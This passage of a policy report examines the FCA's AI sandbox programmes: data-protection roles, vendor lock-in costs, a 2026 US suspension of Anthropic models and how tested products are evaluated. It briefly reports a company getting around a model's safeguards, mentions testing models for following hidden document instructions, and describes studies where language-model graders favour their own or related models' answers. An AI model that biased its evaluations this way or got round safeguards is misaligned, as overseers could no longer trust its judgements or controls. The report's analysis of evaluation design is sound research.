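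A cohort account would complicate the division. If NayaOne held it, the participant would still decide which records to send and why, so the participant would probably be the controller in law, with NayaOne as its processor and Anthropic as a processor for NayaOne. Anthropic's addendum has clauses for transfers from one processor to another, though its general wording calls the customer the controller. NVIDIA's data processing addendum (2025) uses the same concepts and defines a controller as whoever determines the purposes and means of processing, alone or jointly with others. The FCA could therefore become a joint controller if it chose personal data for the tests and decided what participants should do with it, but this is much less likely if it only admits firms and receives reports.

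Anthropic's legal role is harder to classify when it monitors data for safety. Under UK law, a processor that decides why to use personal data becomes a controller for that use. Anthropic chose the 30-day period and decided what to look for, so a critic could argue that the monitoring serves its own purposes. Anthropic's position is that the monitoring is part of the customer's instructions because the customer agreed to it in the contract. That is a reasonable reading, particularly as monitoring also protects customers from account theft. But a bank should not treat the question as settled, and it should mention the monitoring in its privacy risk assessment.

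Taking part in a test programme does not move these duties to the regulator. Under the *Sandbox Terms and Conditions* of the ICO, the data protection regulator, participants remain responsible for their compliance, and the ICO can still take action against them. An FCA participant that sent real customer records to Claude without a lawful reason is unlikely to be treated more leniently.

### The fear of training a competitor

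Banks have years of lending decisions, fraud cases and customer complaints that AI developers would find useful. *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* (PYMNTS, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information, reports that a large American financial services company, a utility and a software company each refused requests for data because they feared that sharing what they know would help a developer become a competitor. The developers are looking for ways to acquire industry expertise without asking companies for their data.

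Those companies refused to give developers data for improving models at specialised work. A sandbox participant that sends a request to Claude is instead buying a service, and the contract forbids Anthropic to train on the request. Willing quotes the company as saying that it "has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, and never will". OpenAI's terms also exclude API data from training, according to Terms.Law. The fear of training a competitor is therefore less justified for ordinary business use than the refusals suggest, provided that employees don't use personal accounts and nobody has turned on the option that permits training.

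Customers still have to take much of this on trust. A bank cannot tell from a trained model whether its requests were in the training data. The bank's right to audit covers Anthropic's handling of personal data, which would help with payment records but not with a fraud rule that contains no personal data. But a developer has strong reasons to keep its promise not to train on customers' data, since many business customers would leave if they found out it had done so in secret.

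A developer can see which kinds of product lead to heavy use of its model and build a competing one, without training on anything its customers send. The confidentiality clause should stop Anthropic from copying a participant's design, but the commercial terms do not stop it from entering the same market, even though they ban customers from competing with Anthropic. For a start-up whose whole product is a set of instructions to Claude, such competition is probably a bigger risk than Anthropic training on its data. The showcase adds to this risk, because each participant describes its product to an audience that includes technology companies.

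## How participants come to depend on the supplier

A start-up that fears competition from Anthropic, or finds a cheaper model elsewhere, can switch developers if it can afford to. Lock-in means staying with a supplier despite a better offer because leaving would cost too much. In a test programme, lock-in can begin with free access in the first weeks and grow over months of work on a single model. The provider may then change or retire that model, or access may end suddenly, as it did for users of Anthropic's newest models in June 2026.

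### How much UK finance buys in

Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that UK financial firms reported in the Bank of England and FCA's fourth AI survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Among the systems that firms rated as highly material, the share was 53%, up from 35% in 2024. The survey drew answers from 196 firms, of which 105 completed the full questionnaire, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

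Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the comparison with 2024 is rough because the respondents and the questions changed, and that the results describe the participating firms rather than the whole sector. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the top ten respondents accounted for 62% of the highly material systems. The 53% figure therefore depends heavily on how a few firms buy AI, and may be a poor guide to the start-ups and charities in the Supercharged Sandbox.

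It also covers every kind of supplier, including companies that sell finished software. The survey's concentration figures are better evidence of dependence on model developers. The three largest providers of model APIs accounted for 54% of firms' reported relationships with such providers, and the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% in their category. In 2024 the top three's shares were 44% for model providers and 73% for cloud providers, according to CMS's *BoE/FCA*. These figures count relationships and don't measure how much firms use each one. A firm that sends 95% of its requests to one developer and 5% to another has two relationships, so dependence could be more concentrated than 54% suggests.

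Many firms described their cloud relationships as critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested an exit plan. Wraight (2026) reports in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* that about 40% of respondents rate dependence on critical suppliers as a high or severe concern now, and 63% expect it to be one within three years.

### Free access and early design choices

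A participant usually chooses its model when it knows least about the product. In the same weeks, it decides which tasks to give the model and which to leave to ordinary software. Free access affects both decisions.

The fraud-detection assistant could use a small classifier to settle most flagged transfers and pass only the difficult ones to a general model, or it could send every transfer to Claude with the customer's full payment history. The second design is quicker to build, and if Claude is free to participants, which the FCA has not confirmed, it costs nothing to run until 31 December. After that, the company pays for every long request, and cutting the bill means redesigning the product. A small team has little reason to try a rival model during the programme, because it would have to pay for that model and accept another supplier's terms.

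The FCA has not published which models participants chose, so the strength of this effect in its cohort is unknown. Firms applied before the FCA announced Anthropic's supply, so some may have planned to use a different model. The offer could even reduce dependence for those firms. For a company that already pays OpenAI, several free months with Claude might be its first serious test of an alternative. In a survey for Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 76% of industry respondents used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's.

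Claude Code creates a weaker tie, because the software it writes keeps working after access ends. But firms that use the same coding tool may end up with the same weaknesses. The Artificial Intelligence Consortium, a group of financial firms, technology companies and academics that the Bank of England and the FCA convene, discussed this in October 2025. According to the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium Minutes*, members described firms whose programs become very similar because they all use the same models for coding support. A flaw in one firm's payment software might then exist in several others.

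### Work that fits only one model

Developers write instructions largely by trial and error. If Claude keeps recommending a hold on rent payments, a developer adds a sentence telling it not to, and after five months the instructions may contain dozens of such corrections. Another model might not make those mistakes and might make different ones. NHS England's scores changed when it merely told the model what job it had, so a long set of instructions is unlikely to work equally well with another model.

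Tools, the functions that a model can call, are easier to move between models. The assistant might use one to look up a payee's history. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI systems to data and software, lets developers build a connection once and use it with several models. In October 2025, consortium members thought such protocols were still at an early stage.

Test records are the hardest part to replace. A firm that switches models can reuse its test cases, but it has to produce and mark all the results again. Cases it added because Claude got them wrong are also a poor way to find another model's weaknesses. Test records support the firm's application for live testing and help its senior managers show that they took reasonable steps, so a firm that switches without producing new ones loses part of its evidence for launching.

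The survey suggests that assurance would be equally hard to transfer. Only 24% of respondents had deep knowledge of the AI systems they bought, against 77% for those they built. For highly material purchased systems, 81% relied on the vendor's assurances and the contract. Anthropic's assurances provide no evidence about a rival's model, so the firm would have to start its checks again if it switched.

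### A worked example of the cost of moving

In this example with invented figures, a rival model would do the fraud assistant's job equally well for £3,000 a month less. Switching would cost £60,000, mostly for retesting, so the saving would take 20 months to cover it.

New models come out so often that the price difference could disappear well before a company recovered the cost of switching to the cheaper model. A company that wants its money back within 12 months would stay with the more expensive one.

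The £60,000 figure is based on the company paying for its models from the start, comparing two of them and keeping its design simple. The table shows how the cost might rise if it instead spent five months building on one free model.

| Work needed to move to the rival | After a paid start with two models | After five free months with one model |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the instructions | £8,000 | £14,000 |
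| Adapt the tools | £7,000 | £16,000 |
| Repeat the tests and mark the results | £30,000 | £42,000 |
| Update risk documents and get approval | £15,000 | £18,000 |
| Total | £60,000 | £90,000 |
| Time for a £3,000 monthly saving to cover it | 20 months | 30 months |

With a 12-month limit, the company would leave its supplier only if the rival saved it more than £5,000 a month in the first case (£60,000 ÷ 12) and more than £7,500 in the second. The free trial therefore lets the supplier charge £2,500 a month more before losing the customer. Anthropic charges published rates under its standard terms, so it could not easily raise one small firm's price without raising prices for everybody. A large bank with a negotiated contract has more reason to worry about this.

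Some of the extra £30,000 would arise even if the trial weren't free, because five months of work on any model leaves more to redo. But free access changes the company's incentive to keep a second model working alongside the first.

### Changes and retirement after the tests

Anthropic's standard terms give no notice period for retiring a version of Claude, and firms seem to have similar trouble with other suppliers. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for February record a discussion of how little control firms may have over vendors' updates, which often come at short notice. The minutes do not attribute comments or give numbers, but staff of Amazon Web Services and Microsoft attended, so suppliers as well as customers were present.

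When a provider retires a model version, every firm that uses it has to retest at about the same time. Firms that don't retest properly may start making the same new mistakes. One workshop at the Consortium's June meeting distinguished outages, which spread problems within minutes, from shared errors, which build up slowly and may appear only when somebody compares firms. The FCA could make such comparisons from participants' testing reports if the reports recorded the model version. Consortium members also thought that hosted services might be harder to replace, according to the Bank of England's minutes for June 2026.

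Retiring a model version can also weaken lock-in. Suppose the provider in the invented example withdraws the version that the company tested, and retesting on its successor costs £30,000. The company must spend that money even if it stays. Moving to the rival costs £90,000, so the extra cost of switching is only £60,000, and the time needed to recover it falls from 30 months to 20. A firm that wants to change supplier should therefore prepare to do so at the next retirement date.

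### Losing access altogether

Participants can prepare for the end of the programme, but it is harder to predict whether a provider will raise its prices, drop a product or run short of money. The Bank of England warned in November 2026 that the large cloud companies' AI-related exposure had passed $4 trillion, and that their financing could come under strain if expectations of AI revenue fell, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026). The Bank was warning about financial markets, not forecasting that any service will close.

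#### The American restriction of June 2026

Governments can also end access. On 12 June, three days after Claude Fable 5 came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to that model and the more powerful Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everybody. Its other models stayed available.

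The Commerce Department had issued the order after a company found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, CNN, 2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that the technique had exposed only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. CNN later identified the company as Amazon, which offers Claude through its cloud.

The restrictions ended in stages:

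- On 26 June Anthropic restored Mythos 5 for some US organisations, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. There were reportedly about 100 of them, which run or defend critical infrastructure.
- On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with the models' security risks, according to the Financial Times, as relayed in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).
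- On 1 July Anthropic restored access, as it records in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Customers who used Fable 5 through other companies' clouds had to wait longer.

The second cohort of the Supercharged Sandbox began 12 days later, so the interruption did not affect it. The suspension probably did little damage to financial firms, because hardly anyone could have built and tested a product on a three-day-old model. The same order would do much more harm if firms had been using the model for six months. If the fraud assistant lost its model for 18 full days, as long as this suspension lasted, employees would have to judge 3,600 transfers without it, at 200 a day. At an assumed ten minutes each, that would take 600 hours.

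UK firms might also fare worse if access were suspended again. In June American customers lost access too, which must have added to the pressure for a quick solution. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that establish users' nationality. A provider with such controls could obey a similar order by cutting off only foreigners, and American customers would have less reason to object.

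OpenAI was also affected. According to Gold's later report, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to a small number of approved partners. Bloomberg reported that the White House later asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK's AI Security Institute until American officials had reviewed them. A British firm that uses Claude and keeps an OpenAI model in reserve is therefore still exposed to decisions by one government.

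### Remedies

In October 2026 the FCA told firms to maintain fallback options and understand their reliance on suppliers, including reliance on a single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). The FCA's own sandbox would be a good place to practise this, but Claude is the only general-purpose model the FCA has announced for the cohort.

#### Several models in one programme

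Offering models from two or three developers would mainly help with early design, because participants could compare them at no extra cost. Hong Kong gets a similar result by letting each institution choose. In a November 2026 paper, techUK, a trade association for technology companies, argued that more choice of AI and cloud suppliers would help financial services grow (Business Quarter, *Financial firms face growing AI dependencies*, 2026). That conclusion suits suppliers that want to sell to banks, but it is right about lock-in.

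Offering participants more models does not guarantee that they will test more of them. A team with five months and two developers will probably pick one model in the first two weeks and stay with it. The FCA could ask each participant to run its final tests on a second model as well, which takes less work than developing on both throughout.

In the invented example, suppose that keeping a second model working costs £2,000 a month, or £10,000 over the programme, and keeps the later cost of moving at £60,000 instead of £90,000. The company spends £10,000 to save £30,000 if it moves, which is worthwhile if the chance of moving is greater than one in three. Many start-ups would judge the chance to be lower and decline. If the FCA or the suppliers paid, start-ups would not have to risk the £10,000.

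#### Version pinning

Pinning a model version protects a firm from silent updates and gives it a stable baseline for comparing a successor or a rival. But it would not have helped in June 2026, when every version of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 became unavailable at once.

The June order left Anthropic's older models running. A firm that had also tested its product on one of them could have switched within hours, using similar instructions and the same contract. Testing on an older model from the same supplier is probably the easiest fallback, but it fails if a dispute or an order affects the supplier as a whole.

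#### A fallback open-weight model

No supplier can withdraw an open-weight model once a firm has downloaded it. Of these remedies, only using a downloaded model would keep the assistant running on the same model if an order stopped American developers from serving UK customers. The firm would have to run the model on its own computers or on those of a host that the order did not affect.

The fallback will usually be weaker than the main model, but it may only have to do a narrow job for a few weeks. Consortium members noted that small language models can be more private and easier to evaluate than large ones, but less flexible. The payments company could train its fallback for a single task, as the Hong Kong bank did with Qwen3-32B, and limit it to recommending "release" or "ask an employee". Some firms may hesitate to use Qwen or DeepSeek, two widely used open-weight families, because they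 are Chinese.

A company cannot rely on a fallback it has not tested, and it has to repeat the tests whenever the product changes. That is a real burden for a company with ten employees, for which a few fixed rules and a queue of cases for staff to handle may be a better fallback than a second model.

#### Exit tests

In an exit test, a firm deliberately turns off its main model and sends the same cases to the substitute. It counts how many decisions change and measures how long the changeover takes. It should also check what happens to work in progress. Consortium members gave the example of a kill switch that stops a faulty system but also holds up payments across the financial system. The payments company might find that its substitute works well but that 150 customers' transfers were stuck in a queue during the changeover.

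A sandbox is the cheapest place to do this. No customers are waiting, and software can mark most of the results because the makers of the synthetic payments know which ones they designed as fraud. The exercise would replace guesses like the £60,000 above with a measured cost, which the FCA could ask each participant to include in its testing report. Firms would then know the cost of leaving Claude before signing a paid contract for it.

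### Small firms' access to strong models

The main argument against worrying about this dependence is that small firms would otherwise have no strong model at all. A debt charity cannot train one, and it may lack the staff to run an open-weight model safely. Members at the Consortium's February discussion thought smaller firms were less willing than large ones to build their own models and more comfortable relying on outside suppliers. Use of AI is already uneven. Almost half the firms in the 2026 survey reported ten or fewer AI systems, while the ten firms with the most accounted for 43% of all reported systems.

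Any company that accepts Anthropic's terms can buy most of its models over the API, so "no access at all" is an exaggeration. The obstacles for a small firm are more likely to be money, skills and the confidence to start. Free access removes the first obstacle for a few months, and the sandbox's mentors and staff help with the other two. Dependence on the supplier becomes a problem only for firms whose prototypes succeed, because a participant that drops its idea in December has nothing to move to another supplier.

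This is a good argument for supplying a strong model, and dependence on Anthropic may well be better for a small firm than having no product. But it does not justify leaving out cheap protections: a second model for the final tests, a recorded version number and one exit test. These would take little away from the help that small firms get, and they matter most to those firms, which have the least money to pay for the move if they are later forced to change supplier.

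## Who evaluates the tested systems

Comparing a product on two models, or running an exit test, helps a firm only if someone evaluates the results fairly. In the Supercharged Sandbox, as in Hong Kong, the firm that hopes to launch the product evaluates them. In AI Live Testing, the FCA's programme for products that serve real customers, the evaluation also involves FCA staff and Advai, the British company that acts as technical assessor.

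### The three phases of AI Live Testing

The FCA picked seven firms for the first cohort in September 2025, including NatWest, Monzo and Santander. Many of them worked on debt problems, complaints or financial advice, according to the FCA's December 2025 statement, *UK Financial Conduct Authority Helps Firms To Test AI Safely*. Eight more, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, were due to start testing in April 2026. The FCA says their projects include payments by AI agents, support for investors and money laundering detection.

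Under the FCA's terms of reference, each firm goes through three phases. In the discovery phase, the firm and the FCA discuss the whole system, including what it is for, who oversees it, how it is built and how the firm has tested it so far. They also cover security, outsourcing and the effects on customers and markets. By the end, they should agree on the main risks. For the fraud-detection assistant, these might be releasing a fraudulent transfer, holding an honest customer's rent, or holding older customers' payments more often than other people's.

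In framework validation, the FCA and Advai review the firm's testing plan, including its proposed tests, controls, monitoring data and timetable. They judge mainly how well the plan addresses the risks identified during discovery. If the payments company planned to count only the frauds its assistant caught, they could point out that the plan ignored honest customers.

In system testing, the firm runs the product in the market and monitors it against the agreed risks and measures. The FCA may ask for the monitoring data, and the firm, the FCA and Advai then assess the findings together.

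In AI Live Testing, the firm produces the evidence, and the terms contain no general pass mark. The scheme is therefore neither an audit, in which the auditor would normally choose which records to examine and sign an opinion on them, nor a certification, in which the certifier would normally compare the product with a fixed standard. The terms have no procedure for cases where the firm and the FCA interpret the findings differently. The FCA can suspend or end a firm's participation at any time, which lets it stop a harmful test but does not help it recognise a misleading result.

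Framework validation is probably the most useful phase, because outsiders comment on the measures before anybody knows the results. That makes it harder for a firm to pick a flattering measure afterwards, provided it keeps to the plan. The FCA admits each firm for one use of AI and expects to discuss any material change to it. The terms do not specify whether a new version of the model counts as a material change.

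### Advai's contract and the evaluation report

Advai's contract is worth £280,560 before VAT, according to the FCA's contract notice, *AI Live Testing Support* (2025). The FCA opened the tender on 8 July 2025 and signed the contract on 22 September. It also assessed possible conflicts of interest, but the notice does not include the assessment.

The price comes to about £18,700 for each of the 15 places in the two cohorts. At an assumed £1,000 a day, that would pay for about 19 days' work. In that time Advai could review a plan and comment on the findings, but it probably could not design and run its own test of each product.

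Advai's contract with the FCA ran until 19 June 2026 and could be extended once, to 17 September, but the second cohort's tests were due to finish at the end of the year. The FCA would have needed another agreement to keep Advai for the last three months, when much of that cohort's evidence was due.

Advai's staff have signed confidentiality agreements and work on FCA laptops with FCA email addresses. These rules protect participants' secrets, but the terms give Advai no right to publish its own findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on evaluators who work inside AI companies, proposes minimum conditions for independence, including full editorial control, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and no significant commercial ties to the companies assessed or payments that depend on the outcome. Advai's contract meets the condition on payment better than the one on editorial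 control. The FCA chose Advai and pays it, so participants cannot choose a lenient assessor, but the public will learn Advai's views only if the FCA publishes them.

In January 2026 the FCA expected to publish an evaluation report towards the end of the year, but by April it had moved the date to the first quarter of 2027. The report will assess whether the programme met its objectives, so it may contain few results for individual products. The FCA has also promised to seek approval before it shares confidential information. The FCA will evaluate its own programme, and the terms do not provide for an outside reviewer like the agency the MHRA paid to study the AI Airlock.

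### Choices that shape the result

A firm can get a flattering result without misreporting anything, because it makes several choices before it runs the first case.

The payments company chooses the task, so it could test its assistant on stolen cards and leave out scams in which criminals persuade customers to send the money themselves, which are harder to recognise. A good score would then be little guide to the danger customers face. The FCA can raise this in discovery, but the firm will already have defined the use of AI when applying.

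The test data matter as much as who does the evaluating. If developers adjust the assistant's instructions using the same cases as the final test, the score partly measures how well they have fitted the instructions to those cases. Good data also go out of date, so a strong result may not hold months later. Respondents to the FCA's consultation described "data drift", in which real cases gradually move away from those a model was trained on and its performance becomes erratic.

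A poorly chosen measure can hide a complete failure. If one in ten flagged transfers is fraudulent, an assistant that releases every transfer is 90% accurate but catches no fraud. The company therefore needs to measure at least the share of frauds the assistant catches and the share of honest payments it holds. Some respondents wanted firms to track outcomes over time, meaning which customers the system accepts, refuses or flags.

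A baseline is what the firm compares the system with. The assistant might look good next to the firm's old software but worse than an employee who has ten minutes for each case. The fair comparison is with what would happen to customers if the firm did not launch the assistant. Firms often can't tell how their results compare with competitors', and some respondents suggested that the FCA publish anonymised performance ranges for similar uses. The FCA and Advai see several firms' results, so they are well placed to do this, although 15 places spread over many uses would give few close comparisons.

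Selective publication adds another bias. Suppose 20 firms each test a tool that makes no difference, using a test that wrongly shows an improvement one time in 20. On average, one firm will find an improvement. If only that firm presents its work, the audience will conclude that the tool helps. Respondents repeatedly asked the FCA to publicise success stories from live testing, which would have this effect. A few made the better suggestion that firms should receive some regulatory comfort for sharing their findings, including failures. Suppliers' contracts can also restrict publication, as NVIDIA's standard terms do.

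Some firms also lack the skills or procedures to make these choices well. In October 2026 the FCA reported that some had no formal process to test, challenge and approve uses of AI, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. Others exaggerated how accurate or reliable their systems were, according to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026). These findings cover the wider sector, and participants in live testing are probably better prepared, since the FCA selects firms that are. As an example of good practice, the FCA described a firm that used AI to rewrite its replies to complaints and asked a sample of consumers whether the new wording was clearer before adopting it.

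### When one model marks another

Firms often use a language model to grade written answers, because people cannot read thousands of them. NHS England did this with its patient summaries. The grader may come from the same supplier as the model under test, and several experiments have found that this biases the scores.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models, including two Claude models, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model had written each one. The researchers compared how each model ranked its own answer with how the other seven ranked it on average. Both ranks concern the same text, so the answer's quality cannot explain a difference. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average.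 Showing the models which model had written each answer reduced the bias only slightly.

Graders also tend to favour related models. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared four families of open-weight models, with no model grading its own answers. Support for an answer was 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points higher when the grader belonged to the same family as the model that wrote it. This seems to be partly because graders can predict a related model's text more easily. Compared with a panel that gave every family equal weight, panels with other mixes of graders changed the outcome of 18.5% of comparisons.

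Older results are more mixed. In *Play Favorites* (2025), GPT and Claude graders gave higher scores to other models in their own families, but Llama and Mistral graders did not. The bias varies too much between models for a firm to apply a standard correction.

A biased grader would do most damage when a firm compares its current model with a rival. If a Claude model grades fraud assessments by both Claude and a competitor, it may favour Claude for reasons unrelated to the quality of the assessments. Where the facts settle the answer, the firm can use ordinary software instead, for example to check whether the assistant recommended holding a payment that was designed as fraud in the synthetic data. A model is more useful for questions of judgement, such as whether an assessment is clear and complete, but its bias also matters most there.

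### How many cases a test needs

Even a fair grader cannot learn much from a small test. Suppose the payments company runs 300 cases and finds no errors. If the assistant's true error rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. Researchers conventionally reject an error rate only if it would produce such a result less than 5% of the time, so the test rules out rates above about 1% but not lower ones. At 200 flagged transfers a day, a 1% error rate would mean two mistakes a day, or 730 a year.

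Dividing three by the number of error-free cases gives nearly the same limit, so the company would need about 3,000 such cases to show that its error rate was below 0.1%.

The calculation is less favourable for rare events. If one flagged transfer in ten is fraudulent, the 300 cases include only 30 frauds. An assistant that caught all 30 could still miss up to about 9.5% of frauds in the long run.

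Comparing two systems usually takes many more cases. Suppose the company's employees make mistakes in 2% of cases and it wants to know whether those who use the assistant make them in only 1%. The standard formula for the number of cases in each group is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.01 × 0.99) ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 2,300

Using 1.96 limits the risk of seeing a difference where none exists to 5%, and using 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The middle bracket measures how much the two error rates vary by chance, and the last bracket is the difference the company is looking for. With only 300 cases in each group, the company would expect about six errors in one group and three in the other, and it would miss the improvement more than four times in five.

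If two systems can each handle the same cases, the company would need fewer cases, somewhere between 800 and 2,300 in total, depending on how often the two make the same mistakes. During a live test, one system can make the recommendations while the other runs silently on the same transfers.

The AI Live Testing terms set no minimum number of cases. A test should last until monitoring data gives a comprehensive view of the risks and benefits, but every firm also has to finish in time for the FCA's evaluation report. At 200 cases a day, the payments company could fill two groups of 2,300 in 23 days. A debt charity with 20 cases a day would need 230 days, longer than the six months a cohort normally lasts. The charity might have to conclude that the product seems to work but the test was too small to show it.

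### A pilot that the developer helped to run

There is no published example of a frontier developer helping to evaluate a participant's product in the FCA's programmes. A study of AI in Kenyan clinics shows what such an evaluation can look like. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built AI Consult on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tool checks a clinician's notes in the background during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert but can ignore the advice.

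Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the tool's introduction in 15 clinics from January to April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half its clinicians access, and the analysis covered 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. The researchers report 39,849 visits in total, but their figures for the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had used the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits.

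In the main period, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool, the group with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors and 32% fewer errors in recording the patient's history. Among patients who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Ten of the 18 authors worked for Penda, seven for OpenAI and one for Nairobi County. OpenAI paid for the study, took part in the analysis and writing, and selected the physicians who rated the visits. Random assignment and blind rating help protect against bias, and the authors disclosed OpenAI's role and reported the weak result for patients.

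The study still has important limits:

- The raters judged written notes. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in what they recorded rather than in the care they gave.
- Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only fairly well on whether it contained an error.
- Only about 40% of patients answered the follow-up call.
- Penda already had a strong quality programme, and its managers coached clinicians to act on the alerts, so other clinics might get different results.

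The researchers also had two OpenAI models rate the visits. GPT-4.1 found 21.5% fewer treatment errors in the AI group and o3 found 19.1% fewer, while the physicians found 12.7% fewer. Another OpenAI model had helped to improve the AI group's notes, and Korom and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have learned to write in ways that language models rate highly. They also note that the models agreed with the physicians more often than the physicians agreed with one another, so the models were not simply poor graders. If the paper had relied on the models alone, its headline reduction in treatment errors would have been about 50% larger.

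#### The later trial

Four days after that study ended, a different team began a trial of almost the same tool in 16 Penda clinics. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report randomly assigning 103 clinicians and enrolling 9,691 patients. They measured how often treatment failed within 14 days, for example because the patient came back with the same symptoms or needed emergency care. It failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other.

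The trial did not show a benefit or a harm. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with plausible values from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers had planned to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, the example calculated above. Because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results and some patients drop out, the number needed in each group would rise from 2,300 to about 3,900. The team aimed for 9,000 patients in all and estimated that detecting modest changes in deaths and hospital stays would have taken more than 100,000.

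| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Authors from OpenAI | Seven of 18 | None |
| Authors from Penda | Ten | Three, two of whom hold stock options in it |
| Funder | OpenAI | Gates Foundation |
| Judges | 108 physicians whom OpenAI selected | Independent panel of six physicians registered in Kenya |
| Main measure | Errors in the notes of a visit | Treatment failure within 14 days |
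| Result | 16% fewer diagnostic and 13% fewer treatment errors | No significant difference |

The later trial is consistent with the earlier study because the two teams measured different things. Agweyu and colleagues also found that clinicians with the tool recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans, so an independent panel confirmed part of what OpenAI's physicians had seen. Someone who saw only the first study's headline might expect patients to recover more often, but neither team showed that they do. A bank's assistant could likewise write better fraud reports without reducing the money customers lose.

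### The case for involving the supplier

A developer knows things about its model that outsiders cannot easily find out. It sees failures across many customers and can warn a firm about a weakness before the test. NHS England had to compare two versions of Claude from the outside to guess where the new one might go wrong. The developer may also be able to check whether test cases were in the model's training data, which would make the score meaningless. It can also help a firm set the model up properly. In Kenya, replies slowed when many clinicians used the tool at once, and Penda had to rebuild part of its software. A test of the slow version would have understated what the tool could do.

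Outside evaluators also need the supplier's cooperation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe a model risk losing that access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that assessors who want access to future models may feel pressure to avoid unwelcome findings. A regulator that keeps the supplier out entirely could therefore get an independent but shallow evaluation.

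The later Kenyan trial suggests a better division of work. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and advice on using its model while Penda was developing the tool, but had no part in the trial's design, data, analysis or publication. Anthropic could help participants in the same way during development and then leave the final tests to others.

### Four safeguards

With preregistration, the firm writes down the task, data, measure, baseline and number of cases before it sees any results, and deposits the document with someone else. Agweyu and colleagues registered their trial and published the protocol. In AI Live Testing, the framework validation phase already produces most of this document, so the FCA would only need to date it, keep it and record later changes. NHS England's team set the criteria for its model upgrade beforehand, so readers can see that the upgrade missed them.

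Held-back data are test cases that the developers do not see before the final test. The firm can set them aside itself, but the test would be more convincing if a regulator or host held them. NayaOne could hold some synthetic fraud cases and run each finished prototype on them only once, because repeated runs would let the firm adjust its product to the hidden cases. If the prototype uses a model through an API, the model's provider also receives the cases during the test, so the host would need new ones for the next cohort.

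The grader should be separate from both the firm and the supplier. Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of models from different families. People should also check a sample of the marks, and two people should mark some of the same cases, because even the trained physicians who rated visits for Korom and colleagues often disagreed. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) recommends that companies pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluator or influencing the outcome. It also recommends allowing "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company cannot pass by withholding information. That finding would also suit a test with too few cases.

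Full publication means reporting every planned result, including failures, with the model version and the number of cases. Agweyu and colleagues published the tool's complete instructions and promised to release data without patients' identities within 12 months. A firm testing a fraud product could not publish that much, because criminals would learn the product's rules. It could still publish how many frauds and honest payments it tested, how often the assistant was wrong on each, and how it chose the cases.

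Smaller firms would struggle to do all this for every product. Some of the work could be shared, since many of them use the same few models. In April, Retail Banker International (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the government was looking at a common testing regime for general-purpose AI used by UK lenders, an idea put forward by Starling Bank's chief information officer. One competent body could then work with the developer to test how often a model invents facts or follows instructions hidden in a document, and publish the results. Each firm would still have to test its own system, because its instructions, data and customers differ from other firms'.

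## Conflicts of interest among regulator, supplier and participants

A person or organisation has a conflict of interest when it has a duty to judge fairly but stands to gain from one particular judgement. The conflict exists even if the prospect of gain does not affect the judgement. In 1852 the House of Lords set aside rulings by the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, because he owned shares in the canal company that had won the case. The other judges did not believe that the shares had influenced him, but they wanted the losing side to be able to trust the court.

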